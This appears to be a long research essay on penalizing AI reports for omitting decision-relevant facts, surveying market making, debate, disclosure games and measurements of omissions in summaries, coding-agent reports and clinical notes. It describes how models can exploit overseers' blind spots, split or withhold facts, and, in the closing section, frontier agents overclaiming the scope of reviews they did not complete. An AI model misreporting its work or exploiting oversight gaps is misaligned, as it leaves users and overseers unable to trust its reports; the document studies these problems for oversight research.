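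A developer could instead put a probability on each kind of reader and penalize the average regret. This removes both the worst case and the flat penalty, but the developer then needs the probabilities. Babichenko and colleagues object that the corresponding step in their own model is as brittle as assuming a known utility, only "one level up". The objection seems overstated for a service with millions of logged requests, because the developer can estimate the probabilities of common kinds of reader fairly well. It is stronger for rare readers with a lot to lose, who barely affect the average.

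Even with a well-chosen class, the utility scale must still be chosen. If every reader's utilities run from 0 to 1, a cyclist who loses a bet about the bridge's paint counts as much as a driver whose truck falls through the bridge. Measuring everything in minutes or money would distinguish these losses, but someone would then have to decide how many minutes a collapsed bridge is worth. The theorems take this judgment about whose losses matter more as an input.

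## Game models: does an adversary force the right facts out?

Once the developer has settled the task class and the utility scale, training sets two models against each other. The reporter learns to write the messages that minimize its penalty, and the critic learns to make the accusations that maximize its reward. Neither is rewarded directly for a well-informed reader, so whether the right facts come out depends on the rules of the game, especially how they value the fact the critic cites.

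### A true fact can mislead

The truck driver at the bridge has rented his truck and assumes it weighs more than 3 tonnes. The rental record, which is part of the full state, gives its weight as 2.5 tonnes. The message "Route A is open and 10 minutes shorter" omits two facts, the weight limit and the truck's weight. If the driver learns neither fact or both, he takes Route A and saves 10 minutes. If he learns only the limit, he takes the detour and saves nothing.

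So the critic can produce a true, omitted fact that changes his decision and leaves him worse off. This fact is beyond dispute, unlike the suspended weight limit, which had the same effect but which a strict judge could have ruled was no limit at all.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give a version with forecasts. A buyer of information thinks an event 10% likely. One true fact would raise her estimate to 40%, and a second would bring it back down to 20%. Her utility is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. Judged by a belief of 40%, moving her forecast from 10% to 40% is worth 0.31. Judged by 20%, which is what the two facts together support, the same move costs her 0.05, so she would have done better to hear nothing. (The paper prints only the gain if the event occurs. These figures average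 over both outcomes, as its general definition requires.)

How much the critic earns for the first fact depends on the benchmark for regret.

| Benchmark | Pay for the weight limit alone | Pay for the first fact about the event |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's belief after that one fact | +60 minutes | +0.31 |
| Reader's belief after all the facts | −10 minutes | −0.05 |
| Realised outcome | −10 minutes | +1.39 if the event occurs, −0.41 if it doesn't |

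Only the belief after one fact reliably rewards the misleading critic. The realised outcome rewards it only when the event happens, which has a 20% chance. The critic's average score is again −0.05, so this benchmark is fair in the long run. But if the rule sets negative scores to zero, the average rises to 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.28, nearly as much as under the worst benchmark. A developer who scores by outcomes therefore has to count the critic's negative scores in full.

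The benchmark to aim for is what the reader would believe after seeing all the facts, which doesn't depend on luck. This is hard to work out in practice because the full state may run to ten thousand lines. Several proposed mechanisms are meant to produce the same result without anyone having to read everything, by letting further players bring up whatever the last one left out.

### Market making

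Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, uses two models and a human. The first model, M, receives a yes/no question and predicts how likely the human will think "yes" is at the end of the procedure. The second, the adversary, receives that prediction and writes an argument. M reads the argument and predicts again, and the adversary's reward grows with the distance between the two predictions. They repeat this until the predictions stop changing or the rounds run out. The human then reads all the arguments and gives her verdict, and training rewards M for predicting that verdict at every step. Afterwards the developer discards the adversary and keeps M.

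The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade "yes" shares, which pay a dollar if an event happens, and "no" shares, which pay a dollar if it doesn't. Suppose the market price implies a 90% probability, so a "no" share costs 10 cents. A trader who can act to lower the probability to 15% buys "no" shares first, and afterwards each is worth 85 cents. Traders profit more from larger price changes, so a stable price suggests that no trader can still profit by moving it. Hubinger replaces the trader's actions with arguments. A stable prediction should then be what the human would think after hearing every argument that could still change her mind.

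In the bridge case, the question might be whether Route A is right for this truck, and M might start at 90%. When the adversary mentions the weight limit, M drops to 15%. When it then mentions the truck's weight, M rises to 97% and stays there whatever else is added. Over many such rounds, M should learn to answer 97% at once. It should also learn to stay near 97% after the limit is mentioned, because the truck's weight came up next in earlier rounds. The adversary then no longer gains anything by mentioning the limit alone.

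Hubinger credits an older idea, Katja Grace's "How to buy a truth from a liar", in which you pay an informant every time his information changes your mind. Paul Christiano concluded that the informant would split what he knows into tiny pieces to collect more payments. In the bridge example, an adversary can similarly gain by dividing the facts. It moves a naive M by 75 points and then by 82 if it reveals the limit first and the truck's weight afterwards, but by only 7 if it reveals both together.

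Hubinger's answer is to require *myopia*, meaning that the adversary optimizes only its reward for the current step. He considers this easier to enforce than a ban on planning across whole episodes, since an overseer only has to detect that the model is planning ahead at all. Myopia stops the adversary from holding facts back for later steps, but it doesn't remove the incentive to tell a half-truth. Against a naive M, a myopic adversary still scores higher by stating only the weight limit, with 75 points rather than 7. The protection comes from M's ability to predict the rebuttal, which M lacks early in training.

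Market making trains M to output a verdict, whereas the omission penalty trains a reporter to choose facts. Hubinger extends market making to open questions by having M predict the text of the human's final answer, which is still a verdict. The adversary may also write anything, including lies, while an omission critic has to cite something true. To deal with lies, Hubinger lets each new adversary question a saved copy of the one that wrote the earlier argument, or inspect that copy's internal workings.

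Commenters on the post raised objections that also apply to an omission critic. One commenter imagines a large number of coins that M and the adversary can see all at once, while the human can look at only one at a time. She counts the heads she has seen and assumes that half of the remaining coins are heads. If 600 of 1,000 coins are heads and the adversary uses ten arguments to show her ten coins at random, she sees about six heads and answers 6 + 495 = 501. M is rewarded for predicting her answer, so it learns to report 501 even though it can see that there are 600 heads.

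A critic that may cite only one small fact can miss an omission that matters only in total. If a log records 600 failures in 1,000 runs and the message mentions none of them, citing any single failure may not be enough to change the reader's decision. The critic must be allowed to cite the total as one fact, and the judge needs a way to check the count.

The same commenter doubted that training would settle on the truth even if there were room to reveal every coin. If the adversary always reveals everything, M learns the right answer, so the adversary can no longer change M's answer and earns nothing. It would do better to withhold coins at random, so that M cannot know what the human will see. Hubinger replied that an adversary that considers how its own behavior has shaped M is not myopic in his sense. The commenter asked how to train a system to be myopic in that way, and Hubinger agreed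 that his suggested methods might not work.

Another objection to market making is that the human has to see every step of a long argument. Suppose the question is the sum of a long list of numbers and she can check only one addition at a time. She would still have to see every addition. Hubinger suggested letting the adversary cite M's predictions for the sum of each half of the list, which leaves her one addition to check. But then wrong answers can support each other. The adversary can justify "8 − 5 = 2" by citing M's prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and justify that by citing M's prediction that 8 − 5 = 2. Simple arithmetic has a natural order from small cases to large ones that prevents such circles, but most questions that people ask of a report have no such order.

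### Buying information about information

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh start from a paradox about selling information. A buyer cannot tell what a fact is worth until she has seen it, and once she has seen it she has no reason to pay for it. In an earlier proposal, the Information Bazaar, a language model inspects the fact and decides for her whether to buy it. But a model that inspects only the weight limit will buy it and mislead the driver as before.

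Their *recursive inspection protocol* lets the inspecting model return to the market before it decides. There it can request information about the information on offer, then information about that, down to a fixed depth. In the bridge case, it would request anything that affects the value of knowing the weight limit, and a seller would offer the truck's weight.

The buyer has to remember everything she learns. In the paper's example, she can eat raw legumes, rice or boiled legumes. Sellers in the first round offer two facts: legumes are toxic, and rice is unhealthy. A seller in the second round offers a third, that boiling removes the toxins. If she remembers this at dinner, she boils the legumes, but if she uses it only to decide which of the first two facts to buy and then forgets it, the best she can do is eat rice.

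Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before she knows what sellers will offer, a rational buyer expects to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that lets her use only information she has paid for. The result doesn't guarantee that she will choose as she would if she knew everything on the market, since some facts will cost more than they are worth.

For training they propose a second mechanism, which generalises market making from yes/no forecasts to any decision with utilities. Copies of a model take turns adding a piece of information. After each piece, the human notes which action she would now take. When no copy wants to add anything, she goes back and values every change of action in the light of all she has heard. Writing *a*ₙ for her choice after *n* pieces, the *n*-th copy receives

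E[ *u*(*a*ₙ) − *u*(*a*ₙ₋₁) given everything disclosed by the end ] − price of piece *n*.

In the bridge case, the first copy mentions the limit and the driver switches to the detour. The second copy mentions the truck's weight and he switches back. Once he knows both facts, he values Route A at 10 minutes and the detour at 0. If there is no penalty for stating either fact, the first copy therefore receives −10 and the second receives +10. A copy that predicts this does not mention the limit. This is the right outcome because the original message needed no correction. In this case, the driver does as well as he would under the all-facts benchmark, without reading the logs.

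The payments also discourage players from rationing information. Apart from prices, they add up to the value of the final action minus the value of the first, so a single player who controls several turns gains nothing by sending the driver back and forth. That player could still gain by ending on a half-truth that nobody corrects, so the paper leaves the number of turns open to ensure that another copy can always correct it.

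At equilibrium, the first copy gives information that no later copy would gain by adding to, and the others stay silent. This need not be the best information. In the paper's counterexample, one fact points to the right action, a second seems to refute it, and a third restores it. Stating either of the first two carries a small penalty, but stating the third carries a penalty of 100, and the right action is worth only 1 more than the wrong one. No copy mentions the first fact, because defending it would require the third.

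The same problem can arise at the bridge. Suppose 2.5 tonnes is the truck's empty weight, the truck is carrying a tonne of cargo, and proving this requires an expensive search of warehouse records. The weight limit now matters, but a critic that raises the limit can expect someone to reply with the rental record, so it stays silent and the driver loses an hour at the bridge. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the reader's loss never exceeds such a "cost of defense", but they have not proved it. They have built a server for the information market, but the training mechanism is still a theoretical proposal.

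### Debate and the price of checking

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, an opponent replies, rather than another copy of the model rewarded for its contribution. One debater wins what the other loses, so the two have no reason to collude. Applied to omissions, debate lets the reporter answer the critic. For example, the critic says that the message left out a 3-tonne limit, the reporter answers that the truck weighs 2.5 tonnes, and the judge rules after hearing both.

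Debate is meant to let a human judge a long argument without checking all of it. One debater breaks a claim into sub-claims, the opponent picks a weak one, and they repeat this until they reach a sub-claim simple enough for a human to judge. In 2020 Beth Barnes described a serious obstacle, the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A debater can build a flawed argument in which an equally capable opponent cannot find the flaw in reasonable time.

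*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by banning arguments that are too fragile. In its example, a model called Alice claims that most of the published papers on a question support a certain assumption. Suppose she says two thirds of them do. If the majority doesn't, she must have misdescribed at least one sixth of all the papers. Her opponent Bob can pick a paper at random from her two thirds and have at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding one she misdescribed, without knowing in advance which they are.

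If Alice claims instead that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single error overturns the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he can object that the claim is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

The protocol measures sensitivity with a number *ρ*, the *fractional block sensitivity*. Each set of sub-claims whose answers would overturn the conclusion if they were all wrong gets a weight, and the sets containing any particular sub-claim can have a total weight of at most 1. *ρ* is the largest possible total weight across all the sets. It is about 4 for the claim about two thirds of the papers. For a conclusion that needs all *n* sub-claims to be true, it is *n*, because a wrong answer to any one of them is enough to overturn the conclusion.

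Solving the same problem from the other side shows how often Bob should pick each sub-claim to have at least a 1/*ρ* chance of hitting an error. If the argument has *d* levels, he catches a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims over three levels, a full check would cover 970,299 items, while with *ρ* = 4 Bob succeeds at least once in 64 attempts on average. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, which an earlier protocol for the same class of problems could not guarantee.

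Li, Xun and colleagues then prove that nobody can do much better if the only way to learn what a human would say about a sub-claim is to ask. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε, a checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)*ρ*^*d* human judgments, where *d* is the number of levels, when every step has sensitivity *ρ* or more and no two final questions are the same. With *ρ* = 4, three levels and 90% reliability, the checker needs at least 52 judgments.

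A reporter's most important claim, "Nothing I left out would change your decision," is true only if it holds for every omitted fact, so with 10,000 omitted lines of log its sensitivity is at least 10,000. The debate protocol would forbid the claim. A checker that can learn whether a line matters only by asking the human would need at least 8,000 judgments to be right 90% of the time. A critic can get by with fewer only if it can predict what the human would say about a line without asking.

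### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have long asked whether it takes an adversary to make a sender reveal unfavorable facts. Suppose a company earns tolls on the bridge and can prove its weight limit with an official certificate. Drivers pay more for a season pass the higher they believe the limit is. If the limit is 40 tonnes, the highest possible, the company shows the certificate. Drivers then know that a silent company has a lower limit, so a company with a limit of 39 tonnes also shows its certificate to keep drivers from assuming its limit is even lower. The same reasoning applies at 38 tonnes and at each limit below that, until drivers can conclude that a silent company has the lowest limit.

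Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published this *unraveling* argument in 1981. It depends only on the reader treating silence as bad news, not on the sender's goodwill. If it always worked, a wary reader would make the omission penalty unnecessary.

This depends, however, on the reader being able to respond to small differences. A reader with only a few options often can't (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026, *Withholding Verifiable Information*). In the paper's example, a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A buyer takes the product with an add-on if she expects quality of at least 3/4, the product alone if she expects at least 1/2, and otherwise nothing. The seller profits only from the add-on. Whenever quality is at least 1/2, he proves that it is and discloses nothing more. The buyer then expects quality of 3/4 and takes the add-on.

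With full disclosure, the buyer would take the add-on only a quarter of the time, but now she takes it half the time. A seller whose quality is above 3/4 has no reason to be more precise, since she buys the add-on anyway. If the product alone earns the seller half as much as the bundle, his best strategy is to group qualities between 1/4 and 5/16, which she would refuse if she knew them, with those above 11/16. She then buys the add-on for the whole group.

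Full disclosure is also an equilibrium of this game, and the best one for the buyer, but the rules don't guarantee that the players will reach it. The truck driver has only two options, so he is in much the same position as this buyer. The omission penalty is designed for decisions that can flip from one option to another, and these are the decisions where unraveling is least reliable.

A reader can also infer less from silence when they don't know how much evidence the sender has. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) considers a hedge fund that trades privately for an unknown number of weeks before it opens to investors, and then shows them its record. The fund can't pick individual weeks to show, but it can hide when the record began. If its weekly returns were low, low, high, high, high, it might show only the last three. However long a record it shows, investors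 can suspect earlier losses, and even a fund that has hidden nothing can't prove it. In earlier models that Jiang reviews, unraveling also fails when the sender can't prove that it has no further evidence.

Like the investors, the reader of an AI summary doesn't know how many log lines there were or what they were about. A critic with access to the full state can show exactly what the reporter left out, which the reader can't learn through suspicion alone.

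### Competing senders

Adding a second sender with the opposite interest can restore disclosure even when the reader has only two options. Suppose the toll company wants the driver on Route A, a café owner wants him on the detour, and both know everything and can prove it. Whenever an omission would send him the wrong way, one of them gains by filling it in. The café owner mentions the weight limit, the toll company replies that the truck is under it, and the café owner has nothing to add. The driver hasn't heard every fact in the logs, but he makes the right choice, which is all the omission penalty requires.

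The argument that an adversary forces facts out depends on hard evidence, which senders can withhold but not falsify. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, study senders who can misreport but face a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. A second, opposed sender exposes some of the first one's distortions but adds its own. The reader gains if the second sender's penalty for lying is high enough. But a very sceptical reader can get almost the full truth from a single sender, and may then be worse off with two. This is a further reason to check an omission critic's facts and penalize it for inventing them.

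Opposed interests don't guarantee full disclosure in every model, either. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier result about senders who commit in advance to what they will reveal and have exactly opposed interests in what the reader believes. Competition forces them to reveal everything under a condition that, in a standard model, requires the reader to have a different best action for every state of the world. A driver with two routes and a hundred possible weight limits doesn't meet this condition. The café owner and the toll company can correct each other after the fact, which makes full disclosure easier to achieve in their game.

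Collina and colleagues replace opposed interests with the condition that the reader's utility is close to a weighted average of the senders' utilities, up to a constant. Suppose two navigation models are both rewarded for saving a driver time, but one also gets a bonus if he takes Route A and the other gets the same bonus if he takes the detour. The average of their utilities includes half the bonus whichever road he takes, so only his time affects which road scores higher. They prove that if the condition holds exactly, and a perfectly aligned model could lead the reader to her best action, she also finds that action in every equilibrium among the biased models. A single critic is unlikely to have the right bias to offset a reporter's, but several critics with different biases might offset it together.

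### Readers with unknown preferences

All of these arguments are weaker when the sender doesn't know what the reader wants. Unraveling works for weight limits because every driver prefers a higher one, so everyone knows that silence suggests a low limit. But if Route A includes a steep hill that only half of cyclists want, a company trying to attract as many cyclists as possible may gain nothing on balance from either mentioning or hiding it. A cyclist can therefore infer little from the company's silence, even if he is as suspicious as the readers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models.

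A shared ranking may therefore be enough without knowledge of how strongly each reader cares, much as it was for the sender in Babichenko and colleagues' game.

The contest between the café owner and the toll company has a different weakness because it relies on the two disagreeing about a known choice. If the driver is also considering postponing the trip and neither business cares, neither has a reason to mention tomorrow's roadworks. An omission critic can raise the option of postponing, but only if the task class includes that choice.

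Collina and colleagues' condition handles uncertainty about readers somewhat better, because the same group of models can serve every reader whose utility is close to some weighted average of the models' utilities. In a test using public opinion surveys, they found that weighted averages of language models' answers matched individual people's answers more closely than any single model's did. This result is encouraging but limited, because matching someone's stated opinions doesn't show that the models would give him a fact he needs, such as one about a bridge.

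### What the critic has to know

The toll company and the café owner have the same information, and so do the copies in Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's training mechanism. Equal information is the hardest condition to meet in practice. A critic cannot flag the omission of a fact it doesn't have, and it cannot identify a half-truth, including its own, without the facts that would complete it.

Paul Christiano called the general problem *informed oversight*. An overseer who trains an agent by rewarding its actions has to know what the agent knows about those actions, or the agent can exploit what the overseer doesn't know. Suppose the overseer rewards original stories and the agent copies one from an obscure novel. If the overseer has never come across the novel, he will reward the copied story, even if he is smarter than the agent in every other way.

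When the full state consists of logs and documents, the developer can at least give the critic the same files. Giving the critic the same information is much harder when the reporter draws on knowledge stored in its own weights. A reporter may have learned during pretraining that trucks of this model weigh 2.5 tonnes, so it could know the weight even if the rental record doesn't mention it. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which discusses market making for groups of language models, connects the method to this problem of finding out what a model internally represents when its outputs may be strategic.

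If the critic is a copy of the reporter, both models have the same weights, and the developer can give them the same observations. But a model may not bring up something it has learned without the right prompt or training. A copy also shares the reporter's blind spots, so if the reporter misses the connection between the rental record and the weight limit, the critic may miss it too.

Christiano later proposed a standard for an adequate overseer, which he called *universality*. Roughly, an overseer is universal with respect to a computation if, once we know what the overseer believes, learning any belief we could reasonably ascribe to the computation would not change our minds. This resembles the omission test, applied to the critic instead of the message. Universality is very demanding because it covers everything the reporter has worked out internally, in any form, and there is no list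 of those things to check against.

If the critic met this standard and searched thoroughly enough, a lack of objections would mean that the message was good enough for every decision in the task class. If the critic falls short, it may raise no objection only because it missed something. Both cases look the same in training and bring the reporter no penalty, so over many rounds the reporter can learn to leave out the facts that the critic tends to miss.

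## Measurements: how often omitted facts change decisions

An omission critic is worth training only if short messages regularly leave out facts that would change what someone does. Researchers measure this by giving the same question to one reader with the full source and another with only the message, then counting how often their answers differ. Such comparisons exist for company filings, coding agents and medical notes. None of them has an adversary read the message and then pick the question, so they measure how much there is for a critic to find, but not whether a critic would find it.

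### Summaries that change an investment judgment

In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 300 quarterly filings and 297 earnings-call transcripts from the large American companies in the S&P 100. Language models compressed each document into exactly 20 bullet points, about 4% of its length. A decision model, standing in for an investor, then read either the original or the bullet points and gave a probability to each of three outcomes for the next quarter: the stock loses more than 5% (bear), gains more than 5% (bull), or does neither (neutral). The researchers chose this one decision for every document and prompted the decision model to ignore anything it already knew about the company.

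The *flip rate* is the share of documents for which the most probable label changes when the bullet points replace the source. Lee and colleagues also report the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, which for three labels equals

½ ( |change in bear| + |change in neutral| + |change in bull| ).

Suppose the full filing leads to probabilities of 10% bear, 20% neutral and 70% bull, and the summary leads to 25%, 35% and 40%. The distance is 0.30, a large shift, but the label is still bull. A move from 20%, 38% and 42% to 20%, 42% and 38% has a distance of 0.04 but counts as a flip because the label changes from bull to neutral.

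With a plain prompt that asked for the 20 most material facts, decisions flipped for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the earnings calls. Some of these flips were not due to compression, because a language model doesn't always give the same answer to the same text. When the decision models reread the originals, decisions flipped for 7.0% of the filings and 5.7% of the calls. The average distance was 0.153 for summarized filings and 0.050 for rereading.

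| What the decision model read | Filings flipped | Calls flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Summary from a plain prompt | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summary from a prompt that named the decision | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Merged summaries from two models | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| The better of two summaries, as chosen by an auditing agent | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The figures are averages over two small decision models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose separate results were similar. On a subset of 150 documents, longer summaries of up to 40 bullet points brought the probabilities closer to those from the source, but the flip rate stayed well above the rereading level.

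The prompt that named the decision told the summarizer that someone would make a bear, neutral or bull judgment from its bullet points alone. It also asked for the comparisons and caveats needed to interpret each figure. This removed about 40% of the flips above the rereading level for filings, but the improvement for calls was small enough that it could be due to chance. A developer who knows the task class can get part of the benefit by describing it to the reporter, so a critic has to outperform that method, which uses far fewer resources.

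The auditing agent in the last row resembles a critic more closely. It received two summaries by different models, searched the source wherever they disagreed, and picked the one that overclaimed less. In a Lockheed Martin earnings call, management described the Golden Dome opportunity as fluid and not yet quantifiable, and warned that old programmes might bring further problems. One summary presented Golden Dome as a main source of new upside and left out the warning, which made the decision model bullish. The other kept both qualifications, and the decision model stayed neutral, as it had with the full transcript. The agent chose the second summary. Across all documents, its choices beat a random pick by 3.7 percentage points on calls and 2.0 on filings, though the gain on filings could be due to chance.

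A flip here means that the decision model reaches a different conclusion than it does after reading the whole source. Comparing against the whole source stops a critic from earning a reward for a half-truth, and is possible because a filing fits into a model's context. But the conclusion from the whole source isn't always the best one. Lee and colleagues also tested their summaries in a commercial system that forecasts stock returns, measuring how well its ranking of companies matched the returns that followed. Forecasts from plain summaries were worse than forecasts from the original documents, while forecasts from the audited summaries were 8.3% better than those from the originals. A model apparently judges some companies better without the other 96% of the text, so some flips must be improvements, and a penalty that treats the full-source decision as correct would penalize the reporter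 for them.

### The add-back test and its placebo

When a summary flips a decision, the cause could be a missing fact, a shift in emphasis or noise. To separate these causes, Lee and colleagues ran an *add-back test*, in which they restored omitted facts to a message and checked whether the decision changed.

A model first split each source into single facts and sorted them into three kinds. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in revenue. Context facts affect how a reader should interpret a headline fact, for example that the rise came from a one-off sale. Boilerplate is background that affects neither the signal nor its interpretation. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the plain summaries. The transcripts were shorter, and their summaries kept most of the context.

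The researchers then added the missing context facts to the summaries that had flipped the decision and ran the decision model on them again. For filings, the model returned to its source-based decision in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% when they instead added the same number of boilerplate facts or facts drawn at random from the same filing. For earnings calls, the figures were 33% with the context facts and 19–27% with boilerplate or random facts.

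Filler alone recovered about half as many decisions as the missing context did, so without the placebos, all of the 37% would look like the effect of that context. One likely reason is that the test includes only documents that had already flipped. Many of these were probably close to a tie, where another reading or any extra text can change the answer back. The effect of the context facts themselves is the difference, 18 to 21 points for filings and 6 to 14 for calls.

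A judge who only adds the critic's fact and reruns the reader model will accept many irrelevant facts as important. The problem is worse for a critic than for Lee and colleagues, because the critic can try many additions and report only one that works. If an irrelevant addition flips a borderline reader's decision 16% of the time and attempts are independent, a critic that privately tries ten will find at least one that works 1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 83% of the time. Training would then teach the critic to look for borderline readers and odd wordings instead of important facts.

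The remedy is to compare each omission the critic flags with a placebo, a true but irrelevant fact of similar length from the same full state. The judge runs the reader model several times with each fact and credits the critic only for the difference between their effects. Scoring by expected regret also helps, because when two options are nearly tied, choosing either one carries almost no expected loss.

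The test is a limited model for a critic because it restored all the missing context facts together, so it doesn't show whether any single fact would have been enough. The lengthened summaries also broke the 20-point limit, so the test doesn't show that the summarizer had room for those facts. In 63% of the flipped filings, restoring all the missing context facts did not bring back the source-based decision. Some of those flips may come from missing headline facts, which a critic could name, but others may come from emphasis or order, which a critic could not report as an omitted fact.

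### What coding agents leave out of their reports

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, compared a coding agent's short reports with its long execution logs. They gave the agent 37 software problems from public Python projects. At four points in each task (after investigating, fixing, testing and assessing the remaining risk), they saved the full log and all the reports the user had received so far. A language model extracted facts from the log and wrote a question and a reference answer for each. The same model then tried to answer the questions, once from the reports and once from the full log.

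Across 4,799 questions, the score was 92.7% with the full record and 52.0% with the reports. The first figure is slightly inflated because the researchers dropped questions that nobody could answer even from the record. The agents scored 93.6% when asked directly, so they could state the missing facts, but only to a user who knew what to ask. The score rose from 52.0% to 73.6% with everything shown on the user's terminal, which was about four times as long as the reports.

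In one task, on the web framework Django, the agent worked out that a password change followed by a visit from another device could crash the site for certain custom user accounts, when it should have logged the user out. Its reports never included this condition, which anyone deciding whether to release the change would want to know. Even on the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the repair, the gap at the last checkpoint was 34.8 points, although the user had by then asked for an assessment of the risks.

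Most of the questions are about what happened, and the answers may not matter to a decision. As the ticket bets showed, every missing fact matters to some imaginable decision, so a gap of 40.7 points could be mostly trivia. Xu and colleagues therefore had two models label 200 of the questions by whether the answer would help a supervisor choose the next step or judge progress or risk. On the 125 questions that both models labeled relevant, the score was 91.4% from the full record and 55.3% from the reports, a gap of 36.1 points (95% confidence interval 26 to 46). If the labels are right, the gap is not mostly trivia, but no human supervisor checked them.

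The reports had often touched on the missing facts. In another Django task, the agent wrote two test scripts, one to capture the settings passed to a database program and one to try the database shell with and without a password. Its report mentioned an end-to-end test with a fake version of the program, but didn't name the scripts or explain what each one did. Two human annotators examined 195 facts that readers of the reports had failed to recover. They classed most of the lost information (55% by one annotator's count and 59% by the other's) as *mentioned but insufficient*, meaning that the report refers to the matter but gives too little detail to answer the question. Facts that the reports never mentioned made up 42% and 34%.

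In a further experiment, the researchers added another mention of the topic to the report in 99 of the insufficient cases. The mention alone didn't improve the score, but adding actual evidence from the record raised it 18.9 points above the version with the mention. The gain was still 13.8 points after excluding cases where the evidence nearly repeated the reference answer.

The judge of an omission game needs a standard for deciding when a fact is missing. If any mention counts as disclosure, the reporter can avoid a penalty by listing topics ("ran end-to-end tests, some compatibility considerations remain") without telling the user anything. Requiring every detail doesn't work either, because the critic can always find one that was left out. A better standard is to count a mention as sufficient if a user with only the report would do the same thing as a user who also has the details.

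Xu and colleagues also tested whether agents could write better reports of the same length. A model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at roughly their original length, either in its natural style or with instructions to target particular kinds of information. The original reports scored 67.2% on this subset of the questions, the natural rewrites 75.5%, and the targeted rewrites 75.7%. The 0.2-point difference between the two kinds of rewrite could easily be due to chance (interval −1.5 to 1.8).

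Targeting worked better with extra space. In a separate test, the researchers left the original reports unchanged and appended a summary. Among facts that readers couldn't infer from the original reports, natural summaries recovered 3% and targeted summaries 60%, but the targeted summaries were more than three times as long. When limited to the length of the natural summaries, they recovered 11%. Most of the apparent benefit of targeting therefore came from the added length, and an omission penalty without a length limit would probably exaggerate the benefit in the same way. Neither test covers a critic's task of naming the specific fact that a specific report lacks.

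A smaller simulation comes close to measuring how often omitted facts change decisions. A model played the supervisor and wrote the agent's next instruction from the reports alone. It then wrote the instruction again with one added fact, which was either omitted from the reports or recoverable from them. The omitted fact changed the instruction in 71.8% of cases, but the recoverable fact also changed it in 52.5%. As with the filings, most of the raw effect came from adding any fact. The paired difference, averaged over tasks, was 18.9 points. Even that difference may overstate the effect of the facts themselves, because only one of the seven new instructions that the researchers inspected explicitly addressed the added fact.

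### Missing facts and a simulated diagnosis

Doctors use notes to work out what is wrong with a patient, so diagnosis is a natural choice for the reader's decision in medicine. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) scored omissions by their importance to a *differential diagnosis*, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. A model reads a conversation between a doctor and a patient and writes the patient history section of the clinical note. The evaluating model then extracts all the facts from the conversation, marks those that the note omits, and lists up to ten possible diagnoses from the full conversation.

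Each omitted fact receives an importance penalty *i* of 1 if the evaluating model considers it critical to the diagnosis, 0.5 if important and 0.1 otherwise. It also receives a uniqueness penalty for each diagnosis it bears on. For this, the model groups facts that point to the same underlying process, and a fact in a group of *n* facts gets *u* = 1/*n*. The total for a note is

sum over omitted facts of max(*i*, *u*₁, …, *u*ₖ),

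where the *u*'s belong to the different groups in which the fact appears.

In one example, a 49-year-old patient complains of fatigue and dizziness, and GPT-4's note omits five facts. Omitting her low haemoglobin carries a penalty of 1, and her slightly reduced heart function 0.5. The other three facts, including a trip to the mountains of Vermont, add 0.1 each, for a total of 1.8. According to the paper, however, the trip could be critical if a doctor suspected Lyme disease, which ticks transmit. If it were the only fact on record that pointed to Lyme disease, the uniqueness penalty would raise its weight from 0.1 to 1.

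This is the only measure here that resembles a critic's search through a task class, because it takes the maximum over diagnoses. The researchers specified the class only as diagnoses, and a model filled in the specific ones for each patient, so nobody had to know beforehand which illness the reader would consider. The uniqueness rule also accounts for facts that matter jointly. If pain and swelling in the same joint are the only two signs of inflammation, the penalty is 0.5 for omitting one, because the other still points to inflammation, and 1 for omitting both.

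Across 118 test conversations, GPT-4 omitted 3.7 facts per note with a total weight of 2.4, and GPT-3.5 omitted 5.6 with a weight of 3.6. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest. Standard measures of summary quality, which compare the wording with a reference note, did not correlate significantly with the omission scores of GPT-4's notes, so a developer who relies on them would not notice these omissions.

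Three doctors reviewed a sample of 330 facts. They agreed with the evaluating model 80% of the time on whether the note omitted a fact, and 89.3% of the time on the fact's importance. These rates are probably somewhat inflated, because the doctors saw the model's answers to most of the questions and could leave them unchanged.

The penalties are also predictions. The evaluating model estimates how much each fact matters, but the scoring doesn't remove the fact and generate the diagnosis again. The add-back results suggest caution about such predictions. Lee and colleagues' sorting model also had to predict which facts would change how someone reads a headline, and restoring the facts it picked brought back only about a third of the flipped decisions.

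### Agents' accounts of their own work

Nearly every user would want to know whether an agent did what they asked. If a user doesn't learn that the agent skipped part of a security review, they may release the software instead of ordering another review. The developer doesn't need a list of users' goals to treat this information as important.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on five review tasks, such as auditing a billing service and checking a set of mathematical proofs. The files fit into each model's context, and the prompt asked the agent to state the scope of its review. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's context. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

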